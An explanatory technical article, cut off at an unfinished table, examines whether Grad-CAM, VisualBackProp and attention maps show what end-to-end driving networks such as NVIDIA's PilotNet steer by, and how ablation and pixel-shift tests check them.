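# Grad-CAM and related attribution maps as evidence of what a driving network relies on

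## How Grad-CAM ranks the inputs of a driving network

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) colours an image by how strongly each region influenced a neural network's output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for networks that classify photographs, write captions or answer questions about a picture. Engineers have since applied it to driving networks, using the coloured image, which they call an attribution map or saliency map, as evidence of which parts of the street the steering depends on. They also condense these maps into rankings, which might place lane markings first, then vehicles, then the kerb.

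The Grad-CAM formula fits on two lines, but choices such as how to handle negative values and how to total the heatmap values over an object matter at least as much, and some of them can reverse a ranking.

### What goes into a driving network and what comes out

A driving network is a neural network that turns camera images, and often other inputs, into steering, speed or a planned path. The older, modular design splits this work among separate programs that detect objects, locate the car, plan a route through traffic and operate the controls. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the alternative as treating the whole chain from sensors to commands as a single learning task.

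The camera is the most common input, but rarely the only one. Many networks also receive the car's speed, acceleration and recent motion as numbers (its ego status), a route command such as "turn left", or distance measurements from a laser scanner. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a more recent survey, also lists radar, detailed maps, goal points and natural language. Some networks output a steering angle and a throttle setting. Others, called planners, output a path as a series of waypoints (future positions of the car), which a separate controller turns into commands.

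Most of these networks learn by imitation. Engineers record a human or an expert program driving, then adjust the network's weights until its outputs match the recorded actions. The training data doesn't include the driver's reasons for braking or turning, so any input that predicts the action will lower the training error, even if it had nothing to do with those reasons. Tampuu and colleagues give a well-known example. A network that receives the car's current speed and must predict its next speed can do very well by copying the current speed, since the two are nearly equal in almost every recorded moment. A network that learns to do this is slow to start moving again after stopping at a traffic light.

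In a modular system, an engineer can trace a bad manoeuvre to, say, a pedestrian that the detector missed. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering has few intermediate results to inspect, so the engineer needs another way to find out which inputs produced the output. The question also matters outside research. In September, Popa (2026) reported in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* that the company will use AI Driver, made by the London company Wayve, for driving assistance in production cars within two years.

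### Convolutional layers and gradients

Grad-CAM requires a network's feature maps and gradients, which are both easy to follow in a small steering network. In *Semantic Label Reduction Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, Khan, Schön and Wenzel (2019) trained such a network in CARLA, a driving simulator, to turn a 128 × 128-pixel colour image into a single steering number between −1 and 1.

The network's first layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a filter, a small grid of weights (here 5 × 5), across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds the products, so the result is large wherever the image resembles the pattern in the weights. The grid of results from one filter is a feature map. The next convolutional layer does the same to the previous layer's feature maps, so it can respond to larger and more complicated patterns.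 Between the convolutions, pooling steps shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. The third and last convolutional layer produces 13 feature maps of 25 × 25 cells. After one more pooling step, two fully connected layers, in which every input feeds into every output, reduce these maps to the steering value.

Each cell in those last feature maps corresponds only roughly to a place in the image. Through the earlier layers, it draws on a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, a quarter of the image's width. Heat at one spot in a Grad-CAM map may therefore come from something a short distance away.

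A gradient is a rate of change. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 moves the steering value by 0.002, the gradient of the steering value with respect to that pixel is 0.2. Networks learn using gradients, so the training software can already compute the gradient of an output with respect to every pixel, or every cell of every feature map, in one backward pass.

### From the input gradient to Grad-CAM

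The most direct way to use this is to plot the gradient of the output at each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score $S_c$ that a classifier gives to a class $c$. They started from a case where the answer is obvious. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$, the size of each weight would be the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, with weights

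$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Each pixel has three such weights, one per colour channel, and the map shows the largest of their absolute values. A very small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

These maps tend to look like scattered dots, which *SmoothGrad* (2017) tried to fix by averaging the maps from noisy copies of the image. They can still be readable for a steering network. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) compared networks trained with different amounts of artificial variation in their images. Lane markers were bright in the map of a network trained with little variation. The map of a network trained with a moderate amount showed more of the markers, but also more noise. The map of the worst-performing network was almost blank.

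Class activation mapping, or CAM, moved the calculation from the pixels to the last feature maps. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with classifiers of a particular shape. After the last convolutional layer, the network reduces each feature map $f_k$ to one number by pooling it over all positions, and the class score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Both steps are sums, so their order does not matter, and one can weight and add the feature maps cell by cell before totalling the cells:

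$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k f_k(x,y)\, w_k^c, \qquad \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y) = S_c.$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map. Zhou and colleagues set the constant term to zero, so the map's cells add up exactly to the class score. Within this architecture, the map therefore divides the whole score among positions in the grid. Stretching the grid to the size of the photograph shows which regions contributed.

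This method works only if the network has this structure. Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of several standard classifiers with the pooling step and retrained the networks on 1.3 million images. In most cases, accuracy fell by one or two percentage points. An engineer with a finished driving network would have to change and retrain it in a similar way, and the map would then describe the retrained network rather than the one in the car.

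Grad-CAM removes this requirement by taking the weights from gradients. Let $y$ be the output to explain, $A^k$ the $k$-th feature map of the chosen layer, and $Z$ the number of cells in it. The weight of each feature map is the average gradient of the output over its cells:

$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

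$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_k A^k\Big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0).$$

On a network with the architecture CAM requires, the gradient at every cell of feature map $k$ equals $w_k^c$. The average is therefore also $w_k^c$, and Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM apart from the ReLU. On any other network, the map no longer divides the score exactly among the cells. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a "partial linearization" of everything that follows the chosen layer, and averaging over positions can add further errors.

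The Grad-CAM paper recommends using the last convolutional layer because it captures the most meaningful patterns while retaining some information about where they are in the image. In the classifiers used in the paper, that layer produces a 14 × 14 grid. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring cells, then usually rescales the values to between 0 and 1 and colours them from blue to red.

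The last step, rescaling, sets the hottest point of every image to 1, whether its raw value was large or tiny. A frame in which the whole picture barely affects the steering can therefore look as vivid as one in which a single lane marking determines it, and a heat of 0.5 in one frame is not comparable to 0.5 in the next.

*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) points out that some implementations labelled Grad-CAM depart from the formula by discarding negative gradients before taking the average. Either choice may be acceptable for a classifier, but discarding them is a larger change for a steering network, where a negative gradient means that increasing the activation shifts the steering towards one side of the road.

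### When the output is a steering angle

Zhou and colleagues mention that their technique also applies to regression, meaning the prediction of a quantity instead of a class, and Selvaraju and colleagues allow $y$ to be any differentiable output. Grad-CAM can therefore be computed for a steering value, but the justification for the ReLU, which holds for classes, does not hold for steering. When the output is a score for "dog", a positive contribution is evidence for a dog, while a negative one most likely belongs to some other object in the picture, so it makes sense to drop it. For steering, both signs matter. In a common convention negative means left and positive means right, so the ReLU keeps whatever pushes the wheel to the right and deletes whatever pushes it to the left.

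Suppose a driving network has two feature maps of four cells each. One responds to a lane marking on the left and the other to a parked car on the right. The gradients of the steering over the four cells of the lane-marking map are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Their average is 0.5, so the marking pushes the steering to the right. The average for the parked-car map is −0.25, so the parked car pushes the steering to the left.

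| Cell | Lane marking, $A^1$ | Parked car, $A^2$ | $0.5A^1 - 0.25A^2$ | Map of $y$ | Map of $-y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Far right | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Near left | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Near right | 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The ordinary Grad-CAM map shows heat only at the near left. An engineer looking only at this map would conclude that the parked car does not affect the steering, although the car pulls it left in two of the four cells. In the near-right cell, the car also cancels a small contribution from the lane marking, which no later step can recover.

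The usual remedy is to compute a second map for the negated output. Replacing $y$ with $-y$ flips the sign of every weight, so the new map contains exactly the values that the ReLU had deleted, now positive. Selvaraju and colleagues use the same method on classifiers to find regions whose removal would make the network more confident of a class. For steering, it gives one map for "right" and one for "left". The two maps need a common scale. If software rescales each to run from 0 to 1, the parked car reaches full red in the map for "left" even though its raw value of 0.5 is a third of the lane marking's 1.5.

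Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value puts regions that raise the output and regions that lower it into one map. The map then shows whether a region matters, but not in which direction. Nye, Triest and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning*, allow for either the ReLU or the absolute value in their maps for a network that predicts how an off-road vehicle will move. *A matter of attitude* (2023) argues, for plain gradient maps on classifiers, that mixing the two signs in one image is confusing and that two separate images are better. The case for separate images seems stronger for steering, since left and right are different manoeuvres.

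Nye and colleagues also had to choose which output to explain. Their network predicts six quantities at each of 50 time steps, and they took the gradient of just one of those 300 numbers, the forward position at the first step, because they thought the maps for the others looked similar. A planner that outputs waypoints raises the same problem, and *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) merges the maps for a waypoint's two coordinates.

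An attribution map can also highlight what keeps the steering angle near its current value. *Visualizing attention on self driving car*, a notebook.community tutorial on a toy self-driving car, computes three maps for a frame in which the network outputs −0.93, a hard left. One uses the gradients as they are, one negates them, and the "maintain" map uses the absolute value of one divided by the gradient, so that gradients closest to zero give the most heat. The hottest region in the "maintain" map was an object in the right-hand corner of the room, and the tutorial interprets this as a sign that the object was keeping the car on its course.

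A small gradient means that slight changes to a region barely affect the steering. This is also true of every region the network ignores, so dividing by the gradient cannot distinguish those regions from an object that keeps the steering steady.

In a follow-up test, the lane marker was edited out of the photograph, and the output went from −0.93 to −0.9986. This was taken as evidence that the objects in the room were causing the left turn, but the objects were still in the edited photograph. The edit shows only that the network did not need the marker to steer left in this frame. A network that steered left on any input would have given the same result, and only a photograph without the objects could show whether they caused the turn. The small shift further left fits the ordinary map, in which the left part of the lane contributed most to steering right.

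A more general difficulty behind these is that a predicted quantity, such as a steering angle, has no natural reference point, so the user has to supply one. A classifier does have one, the boundary where the score for a class is zero, and an explanation can account for the distance from there. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, therefore advise against applying explanation methods built for classifiers to regression without adapting them. The choice of reference can change the explanation. The bend in the road explains why a network steers 20 degrees rather than 0, but a cyclist on the inside of the bend may explain why it steers 20 rather than 15. Grad-CAM doesn't take the user's reference into account. It multiplies feature maps by gradients and so implicitly compares each activation with zero, a state the layer might never be in on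 a real street.

Letzgus and colleagues also want an explanation to use the same unit as the prediction, so the contributions to a steering angle would be in degrees. Rescaling a Grad-CAM map to run from 0 to 1 removes any such unit.

### From a map to a ranking

To compare how much traffic lights and the road surface matter to the network, an engineer has to combine the Grad-CAM map with outlines of the objects. The outlines come from human labels, a second network that assigns each pixel to a category, or the simulator that rendered the scene. The engineer then reduces the map's values inside each outline to one number, usually a sum or a mean.

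Ranking objects by total heat and by mean heat can give opposite orders for the same map. In an invented frame, a traffic light covers 800 pixels at a heat of 0.9 and the road covers 100,000 pixels at a heat of 0.1. By sum, the road ranks first, with 100,000 × 0.1 = 10,000 against the light's 800 × 0.9 = 720. By mean, the light ranks first, with 0.9 against the road's 0.1.

The two rules measure different things, and neither is wrong. The sum measures how much of the total heat an object accounts for, so it favours large regions such as road, sky and buildings. The mean measures heat per pixel, so it favours small objects that happen to sit on a hot spot. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) uses the mean, and where a method produces negative values, it averages first and then takes the absolute value. A segment whose pixel values all have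 the same sign therefore ranks above one with equally strong values of mixed sign. For steering, that rule would lower the rank of a vehicle whose left and right edges push the output in opposite directions.

Grad-CAM also has trouble separating small objects from their surroundings. In many networks the last feature maps are 32 times coarser than the image in each direction, so one cell covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, more than the entire traffic light in the example. The heat inside the light's outline then comes mostly from a cell that also covers parts of the pole and the sky, and interpolation blurs it further. A mean of 0.9 for the light could therefore be due to the pole.

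Which regions count as highlighted is also a matter of convention. To draw boxes around objects, Zhou and colleagues kept only regions above 20% of the map's maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues used 15%. Either threshold removes the road in the example, even though its total heat is 93% of the two objects' combined heat. If an engineer rules out the road because it isn't highlighted, that conclusion reflects choices about thresholds and area and shows little about the network.

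Khan and colleagues built two kinds of ranking for steering to find out which of CARLA's 13 object categories a steering network needs. They first applied Grad-CAM to the network described above and examined the heatmaps for sample images. The heatmaps highlighted fences, road lines, a vehicle, the boundary between sidewalk and road, and the road itself. In one set of samples, they highlighted the road lines but not the shadows across the road.

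Khan and colleagues then trained a network whose input was the categories themselves, as 13 separate layers. They set one layer at a time to zero and recorded how much the steering error rose. Removing sidewalks or road lines raised it dramatically, and removing roads or fences had the next largest effect. They read this as confirmation of the Grad-CAM images.

The Grad-CAM and removal rankings agree, but only loosely. The heat maps came from a network that took in colour images, and the removal scores came from another that took in category layers. The comparison also relies on judging sample images by eye, with no Grad-CAM score per category. Both rankings concern only steering, since the throttle was fixed throughout. Khan and colleagues later merged pedestrians into a category called "other", and the steering test error hardly changed (9.11 against 9.15, in thousandths). Because a ranking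 of inputs applies to only one output, this result does not show that a car can do without information about pedestrians. Drivers mostly respond to pedestrians by braking, which this network could not do.

### Sensitivity, reliance and faithfulness

One half of that experiment measured sensitivity and the other measured reliance. Sensitivity is how much the output changes for a very small change in an input, which is what a gradient measures. Reliance is how much the output, or the driving, changes when an input is removed or replaced. Khan and colleagues measured reliance by ablation, which means removing an input, for example by setting it to zero, and recording the effect.

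The output's sensitivity to an input can understate or overstate the network's reliance on it. Suppose a network turns the wheel by 10 degrees whenever a lane marking is clearly visible, and the turn does not grow as the marking gets brighter. Fading the paint slightly changes nothing, so sensitivity is zero. Painting the marking over takes the angle from 10 degrees to 0, so reliance is 10 degrees. For the opposite case, suppose the steering is $5u + 0.1v$, where $u$ is currently 0.01 and $v$ is 10. The output is fifty times as sensitive to $u$ as to $v$, yet setting $u$ to zero removes only 0.05 and setting $v$ to zero removes 1. Letzgus and colleagues make the same distinction between a weight and a contribution, which is the weight times the distance of the input from its reference value. Grad-CAM lies somewhere between the two, since it multiplies an averaged gradient by the actual activation.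 This helps in the second case but not in the first, where the gradient is zero and the product is therefore zero too.

Faithfulness is how well an attribution map agrees with the network's measured reliance. Selvaraju and colleagues tested it on classifiers by covering patches of an image one at a time, recording the change in the class score, and comparing the resulting ranking of patches with the map's ranking. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for a sharpened version of the input gradient, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. These results support their claim that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the other two methods, but even on the kind of network it was designed for, its ranking of regions was only weakly related to the ranking produced by covering them.

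Ablation is also an imperfect test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that "importance" has no rigorous definition, and that removing part of an input introduces a disturbance of its own. A change in the output may be due partly to the missing object and partly to the strange-looking hole it left. Khan and colleagues had the same concern, and suggest that road lines could be relabeled as road instead of zeroed, so that the lines vanish and the street stays whole. The equivalent for a photograph is a counterfactual edit, which replaces part of the image with a realistic alternative, such as empty road where a pedestrian stood.

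Testing inputs one at a time also fails when they are redundant. If the left and right lane markings are each enough to keep the car in its lane, removing either one changes nothing, so the test scores both at zero. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that Letzgus and colleagues review, deals with this by testing each input in combination with every possible subset of the others. The number of subsets doubles with each added input, so an exact calculation is usually impractical beyond 15 or 20 inputs.

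With steering, the engineer must also decide what to record. Removing the best evidence for a class lowers that class's score, but removing an input can move a steering angle either way, as *BEExAI* (2024) notes of regression in general. In a plain average over many frames, left and right changes would cancel. The engineer can instead record the absolute change in the angle, or the rise in error against the recorded driver, which Khan and colleagues used. An input that often changes the angle, but moves it towards the driver's angle as often as away from it, scores high on the first measure and near zero on the second. For planners the natural unit is distance. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) gives each object's relevance as the displacement of the planned path in metres, with 0 metres for everything behind the car in its example.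 An engineer can judge whether a displacement of 5 centimetres is negligible, but cannot judge a heatmap value in the same way.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

All of these measurements can be made on recorded drives. In this open-loop testing, the network receives each recorded frame, the engineer compares its output with what the driver did, and the next recorded frame follows regardless of that output. In closed-loop testing, the network drives, usually in a simulator, and its next camera image depends on what it just did. *Lao Siji* (2026), for example, reports an open-loop score and closed-loop results from three simulators that reconstruct real streets and render them along the path the network drives. Closed-loop tests can still rely partly on recordings. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the car.

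The difference between open-loop and closed-loop effects matters for reliance because small steering errors can accumulate. If a network was trained on a driver who kept to the middle of the lane, its training data contains no images from the edge. Suppose removing an input shifts the steering by half a degree. The open-loop effect is half a degree in every frame, but in closed loop the car may drift until the images no longer resemble the training data, or it may correct itself within a second. An engineer can't tell from the open-loop measurement which will happen.

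*AutoE2E* (2026) trained and scored a driving network in open loop, then let it drive in five simulated scenes. The car hit nothing, but in four of the scenes it left the road within 2.5 to 4.1 seconds. An ablation traced the fault to one input, the history of the car's own yaw rate (how fast it is turning). In closed loop, each slight turn entered this history and led the network to keep turning. With the history set to zero and the recorded frames replayed, the plan stayed within about 2 degrees of straight, even at moments when the live run had already drifted 5 to 10 degrees off its lane. The paper had not yet tested closed-loop driving without the history. The history is a short list of numbers with no position in the camera image, so a Grad-CAM map of that image could not have shown its influence.

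## NVIDIA's test of what PilotNet steers by

In 2017 the chip maker NVIDIA tested whether the regions that an attribution map highlights control a car's steering. The network was PilotNet, which takes a single image from a front-facing camera and outputs a steering command. NVIDIA made the map with VisualBackProp, a method designed for steering networks, but the same test would work on a Grad-CAM map.

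### The network

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained the network to imitate human drivers, using about 72 hours of recordings collected by March 2016. The network outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, with a negative sign for left turns. A right-hand bend with a radius of 100 metres is 0.01, and straight ahead is 0. On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel, New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

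PilotNet is small, with about 250,000 parameters. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues, 2017) reports the test and gives the layer sizes below. The last column follows from the filter sizes and how far each filter moves at a time.

| Layer | Filter and step | Feature maps | Height × width | Image patch behind one cell |
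|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | – | 3 | 66 × 200 | 1 × 1 |
| Convolution 1 | 5 × 5, step 2 | 24 | 31 × 98 | 5 × 5 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5, step 2 | 36 | 14 × 47 | 13 × 13 |
| Convolution 3 | 5 × 5, step 2 | 48 | 5 × 22 | 29 × 29 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3, step 1 | 64 | 3 × 20 | 45 × 45 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3, step 1 | 64 | 1 × 18 | 61 × 61 |

Three fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons then reduce the last feature maps to the steering value.

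Those last feature maps have only one row, so a Grad-CAM map computed at that layer, the one Selvaraju and colleagues recommend, would be a single row of 18 numbers. Stretched over the image, they would form vertical stripes, which could separate the left of the road from the right but not a lane marking from a car directly above it in the picture. An earlier layer would give more rows, but even the third has only five.

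Grad-CAM's averaging could also give a weight near zero to a feature map that largely determines the steering. The fully connected layers give each of the 18 positions in the row its own weights, so a lane marking may push the steering in opposite directions depending on whether it appears on the left or the right. Those gradients could cancel when Grad-CAM averages them.

### How VisualBackProp builds its map

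*VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Choromanska and colleagues, 2016) is based on the intuition that the deeper a layer is in a network, the less irrelevant information its feature maps contain. Deeper maps are also coarser, so the method uses them to filter the sharp but cluttered maps from shallower layers.

The software first averages the feature maps within each layer into a single map. In PilotNet, the fifth layer's 64 maps become a strip of 18 values. The software enlarges this strip to 3 × 20 cells, the size of the fourth layer's maps, by copying each value to every cell its filter covered and adding the copies where they overlap. It then multiplies the result, cell by cell, by the fourth layer's average map, so the product is high only where both layers were active. It enlarges that product to 5 × 22, multiplies it by the third layer's average map, and continues this way down to the 66 ×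 200 image, where it rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.

Producing the map takes less computation than running the network, so it can be shown live in the car. The later conference version, *Visualbackprop* (2018), reports that the method gives similar results to layer-wise relevance propagation and runs around ten times as fast. Layer-wise relevance propagation redistributes the output value backwards through the layers.

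The procedure uses no gradients. The *VisualBackProp* paper defends this choice by arguing that a pixel with a large gradient may still contribute little. It defines the contribution of a pixel $X$ by following every path $P$ from that pixel to the last convolutional layer:

$$\phi(X) = v(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}\frac{a_e}{a_e+b_e}\,w_e .$$

Here $v(X)$ is the pixel's value, and $a_e$, $b_e$ and $w_e$ are the activation, bias and weight belonging to each connection $e$ on the path. What VisualBackProp actually computes is simpler:

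$$\phi_{VBP}(X) = c\cdot v(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P} a_e ,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The weights have dropped out, so a connection that suppresses a neuron counts as much as one that excites it. Bojarski, Choromanska and colleagues also tried a slower version that computes the first formula exactly. They saw no visible difference, and suggest that the two formulas may order pixels in nearly the same way.

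Both formulas stop at the last convolutional layer, and neither uses the steering value. Nearly half of PilotNet's parameters, about 121,000 going by the layer sizes, are in the fully connected layers after that point. If an engineer set the final weights to zero, the network would always steer straight ahead, but the VisualBackProp map would not change. The map would also stay the same if the engineer reversed the sign of the output, which would make the car turn left at every right-hand bend.

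The map shows where the convolutional layers respond strongly, but it can't by itself show what determines the steering angle. Training provides part of the reason to connect those responses to the angle, since it adjusted the filters only to improve the steering. But both *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* and the 2017 paper note that this kind of training leaves no clean boundary between the layers that extract features and those that control the car. The fully connected layers may well not use some of what the filters detect.

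*Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) tried to close this gap for a self-driving wheelchair by accounting for the fully connected layers and adding a normalization step. The highlighted regions became clearer, including a stop sign where the wheelchair had stopped, but the improvement was judged by eye.

### What the maps highlighted

On NVIDIA's example images, the maps highlight lane lines and the bottom edges of cars, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. Where the road has no markings, they highlight parked cars or the grass at the roadside. One map highlights a partly hidden construction vehicle, although Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues believe no such vehicle appeared in the training data. They conclude that PilotNet learned features that "make sense" to a human.

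The *VisualBackProp* paper draws stronger conclusions from maps of this kind, using a similar network trained on public driving data. In one pair of consecutive frames, the left lane marking disappears and the right one lights up, which Bojarski, Choromanska and colleagues take as a strong sign that the network switched to the best cue available. The rescaling alone could produce the same picture, because everything else in the map gets brighter when the brightest region is lost. In another frame, the map skips the parts of a lane marking that lie in shadow, and they infer that the network needs more training images with shadows. The network may need them, but its steering error in that frame was only 0.83 degrees.

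### The pixel-shift experiment

To find out whether the highlighted objects control the steering, Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues selected every pixel where the map exceeded a threshold and extended the selected area by 30 pixels. They then shifted only the selected pixels sideways and gave the altered image to PilotNet. They repeated the test shifting only the background, and then the whole image. For each size of shift, they plotted the median change in 1/r over 200 images.

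Shifting the salient pixels changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. The authors were therefore confident that their method finds the regions that matter most for steering, and Tampuu and colleagues also treat the experiment as confirming that these regions are relevant.

The experiment is better evidence than visual inspection of the maps because it measures reliance through the network's actual output, including the effect of the fully connected layers. The result could have contradicted the map, since shifting the highlighted area would have had little effect if PilotNet had steered mainly by something outside it. The background shift is also useful because it bears on whether an engineer can rule out the regions the map leaves dark.

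PilotNet had also been trained on images shifted sideways. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that an early version kept drifting off a path when it drove a small robot. The engineers fixed this by adding training images in which all the pixels were moved left or right by the same amount, to imitate a vehicle pointing slightly the wrong way, and pairing them with the steering that would correct it. A network trained this way should respond in proportion to a shift. The experiment therefore mostly identifies the pixels PilotNet uses to determine how the car is placed on the road, rather than all the pixels that affect its steering.

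### How much the result depends on the mask

The test's main weakness is the size of the selected area. Extending a single pixel by 30 pixels in every direction gives a patch 61 pixels across, as wide as the area behind one cell of PilotNet's last convolutional layer. That width fits the dilation's stated purpose of allowing for the growing span of the deeper layers, but it is also nearly the full height of a 66 × 200 image. If the 30 pixels refer to that image, one highlighted pixel near the centre takes up between 21% and 28% of the frame, depending on whether the dilation is round or square. Two upright lane markings, one on each side of the road, would take up about 61%.

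Moving 61% of an image should have a larger effect than moving the other 39%, even if the selection were poor. The 2017 paper gives neither the threshold nor the average area of the mask, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from area alone. It also reports no control using random masks of equal area, which would have settled this. If shifting random masks produced, say, half the effect of shifting the whole image, the map would clearly be informative, but if they produced nine tenths, it would add very little.

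The paper also doesn't report a shift test with an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using PilotNet. Lane markings, kerbs and the undersides of cars all have sharp edges. So does the silhouette of a valley, which a VisualBackProp map highlighted for another steering network in *Deep Steering* (2017). A mask made from edges alone might have passed the shift test just as well. PilotNet's maps didn't highlight the crosswalk, which suggests that they are more selective than a plain edge detector, though a detector tuned to upright edges would have missed it too.

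Shifting part of an image also creates seams. The shifted pixels cover part of the scene on one side and leave a gap on the other, and the paper doesn't explain what filled the gap. A new vertical edge in the road could itself affect the steering. This problem seems less serious than the one about area, because shifting the background creates seams along the same boundary but had little effect. The wide dilation also helps by keeping the seams some distance from the highlighted objects.

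However, the background shift may have had little effect because it barely changed the image, as happens when plain asphalt slides sideways over more asphalt. If the background was mostly smooth surfaces, the shift could have had little effect even on a network that relied on them, for example to tell road from grass. Replacing the asphalt with grass would be a much stronger test.

The median can also hide exceptions. Suppose shifting the background did nothing in 160 of the 200 images but changed the steering sharply in the other 40. The median change would still be zero, even though those 40 images would matter most for a car.

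### Why the experiment does not rank the objects

Even with a perfect control, the result would apply only to the highlighted area as a whole. Suppose the mask in one frame contains lane markings, a parked car and a bush, and shifting all three by ten pixels changes 1/r by 0.01. The lane markings might account for the entire change, or all three objects might contribute, and the experiment would give the same number either way. Brightness in the map can't rank the objects by their effect on steering, because it depends on activations and not on what the fully connected layers do with them.

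Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues name bushes and unusual vehicles among the things PilotNet learned to recognize. Their evidence for those objects is maps of individual frames. A caption in the 2020 paper *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* states that a front loader on the right and the curb on the left guide PilotNet in one scene. Shifting only the front loader would test whether the loader affects steering, provided the shifted region was not dilated so far that it included the neighbouring road edge. Other researchers masked highlighted regions one at a time in a different steering network, which came closer to ranking the regions by influence.

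### A cue that surfaced another way

NVIDIA later discovered that some versions of PilotNet were using an unintended cue. By then the network output a path instead of a steering angle, and the monitor in the test car still displayed the VisualBackProp map. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues report that in mid-2019, new versions kept improving in NVIDIA's simulator but became less stable on real roads.

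The simulator warps recorded video to imitate the view from a slightly different position, treating the world as flat. This distorts upright objects such as utility poles, and the distortion depends on how far the simulated car is from the recorded car's path. The training images contained the same distortions, and the networks had learned to steer by them. The engineers got their first hint of this when networks trained only to stay in lane made perfect lane changes in simulation wherever the human driver in the recording had changed lanes. The published account does not describe using the saliency map to make the discovery.

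The map might not have helped much, because a pole or a parked car can be bright in it whether the network uses the object's position or its distorted shape. Some of the artefacts were also too subtle for people to see.

The engineers instead measured the problem by how the network drove. A person drove the same route on a New Jersey highway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and the network then drove in simulations made from each recording. It scored 0% if it took the same line both times, as a network that steers by the road should, and 100% if it copied the human's offset exactly. Networks trained on the paths of human drivers often scored above 50%. The engineers then trained new networks on hand-marked lane centres, and these scored below 5% and drove well on real roads.

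## Masking attended regions one at a time in a steering network

NVIDIA's pixel-shift experiment moved everything its map highlighted at once, so it could not separate the effect of one highlighted object from that of another. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, instead divided a heat map into candidate regions, masked each one separately, and kept only those whose masking made the steering prediction worse. They discarded more than half of the regions on the two datasets for which they give figures.

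### A network with built-in attention

The network starts with five convolutional layers modelled on PilotNet's. These turn an 80 × 160-pixel image into a grid of 10 × 20 locations, with 64 numbers (features) describing each one. An attention step then multiplies all the features at location $i$ by a single weight:

$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp\big(f(x_{t,i}, h_{t-1})\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(f(x_{t,j}, h_{t-1})\big)}.$$

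Here $x_{t,i}$ stands for the features at that location in frame $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the network's memory of earlier frames, and $f$ is a trained layer that gives each location a score. Every weight is positive and the 200 weights add up to 1, so the average weight is 0.005. A recurrent layer takes in the weighted features and carries the memory from frame to frame, and the network outputs 1/r, as PilotNet does. The network learns all of this from recorded human steering, without labels for where to look.

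Engineers can compute a Grad-CAM map for a trained network without changing its output. Attention weights are used to calculate the steering, so engineers have to build them in before training. A low weight reduces the features from its location, but later layers may not use the features that a high weight lets through. The weight also doesn't show whether a region pushes the steering left or right, or how large its features were before weighting. A feature of 1 with a weight of 0.02 contributes 0.02 to the next layer's input, while a feature of 10 with a weight of 0.005 contributes 0.05.

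In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights show which inputs matter most to networks that classify text. They deleted inputs to the attention layer in order of attention weight until the classification changed, then did the same in order of the gradient with respect to each weight. In ten of the 16 networks that process words in context, the gradient order changed the classification with fewer deletions for more than half of the test documents. Researchers also dispute whether attention counts as an explanation. According to the survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021), some argue from experiments that it does not, while others reply that this depends on the definition of an explanation.

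Kim and Canny trained and tested their network on more than 1.2 million frames, about 16 hours of driving in California. The errors below are average differences, in degrees, between the predicted steering angle and the human driver's on test frames. The range in the last column covers three versions of the attention network.

| Dataset | Frames | Driving | No attention, fully connected | No attention, recurrent | With attention |
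|---|---|---|---|---|---|
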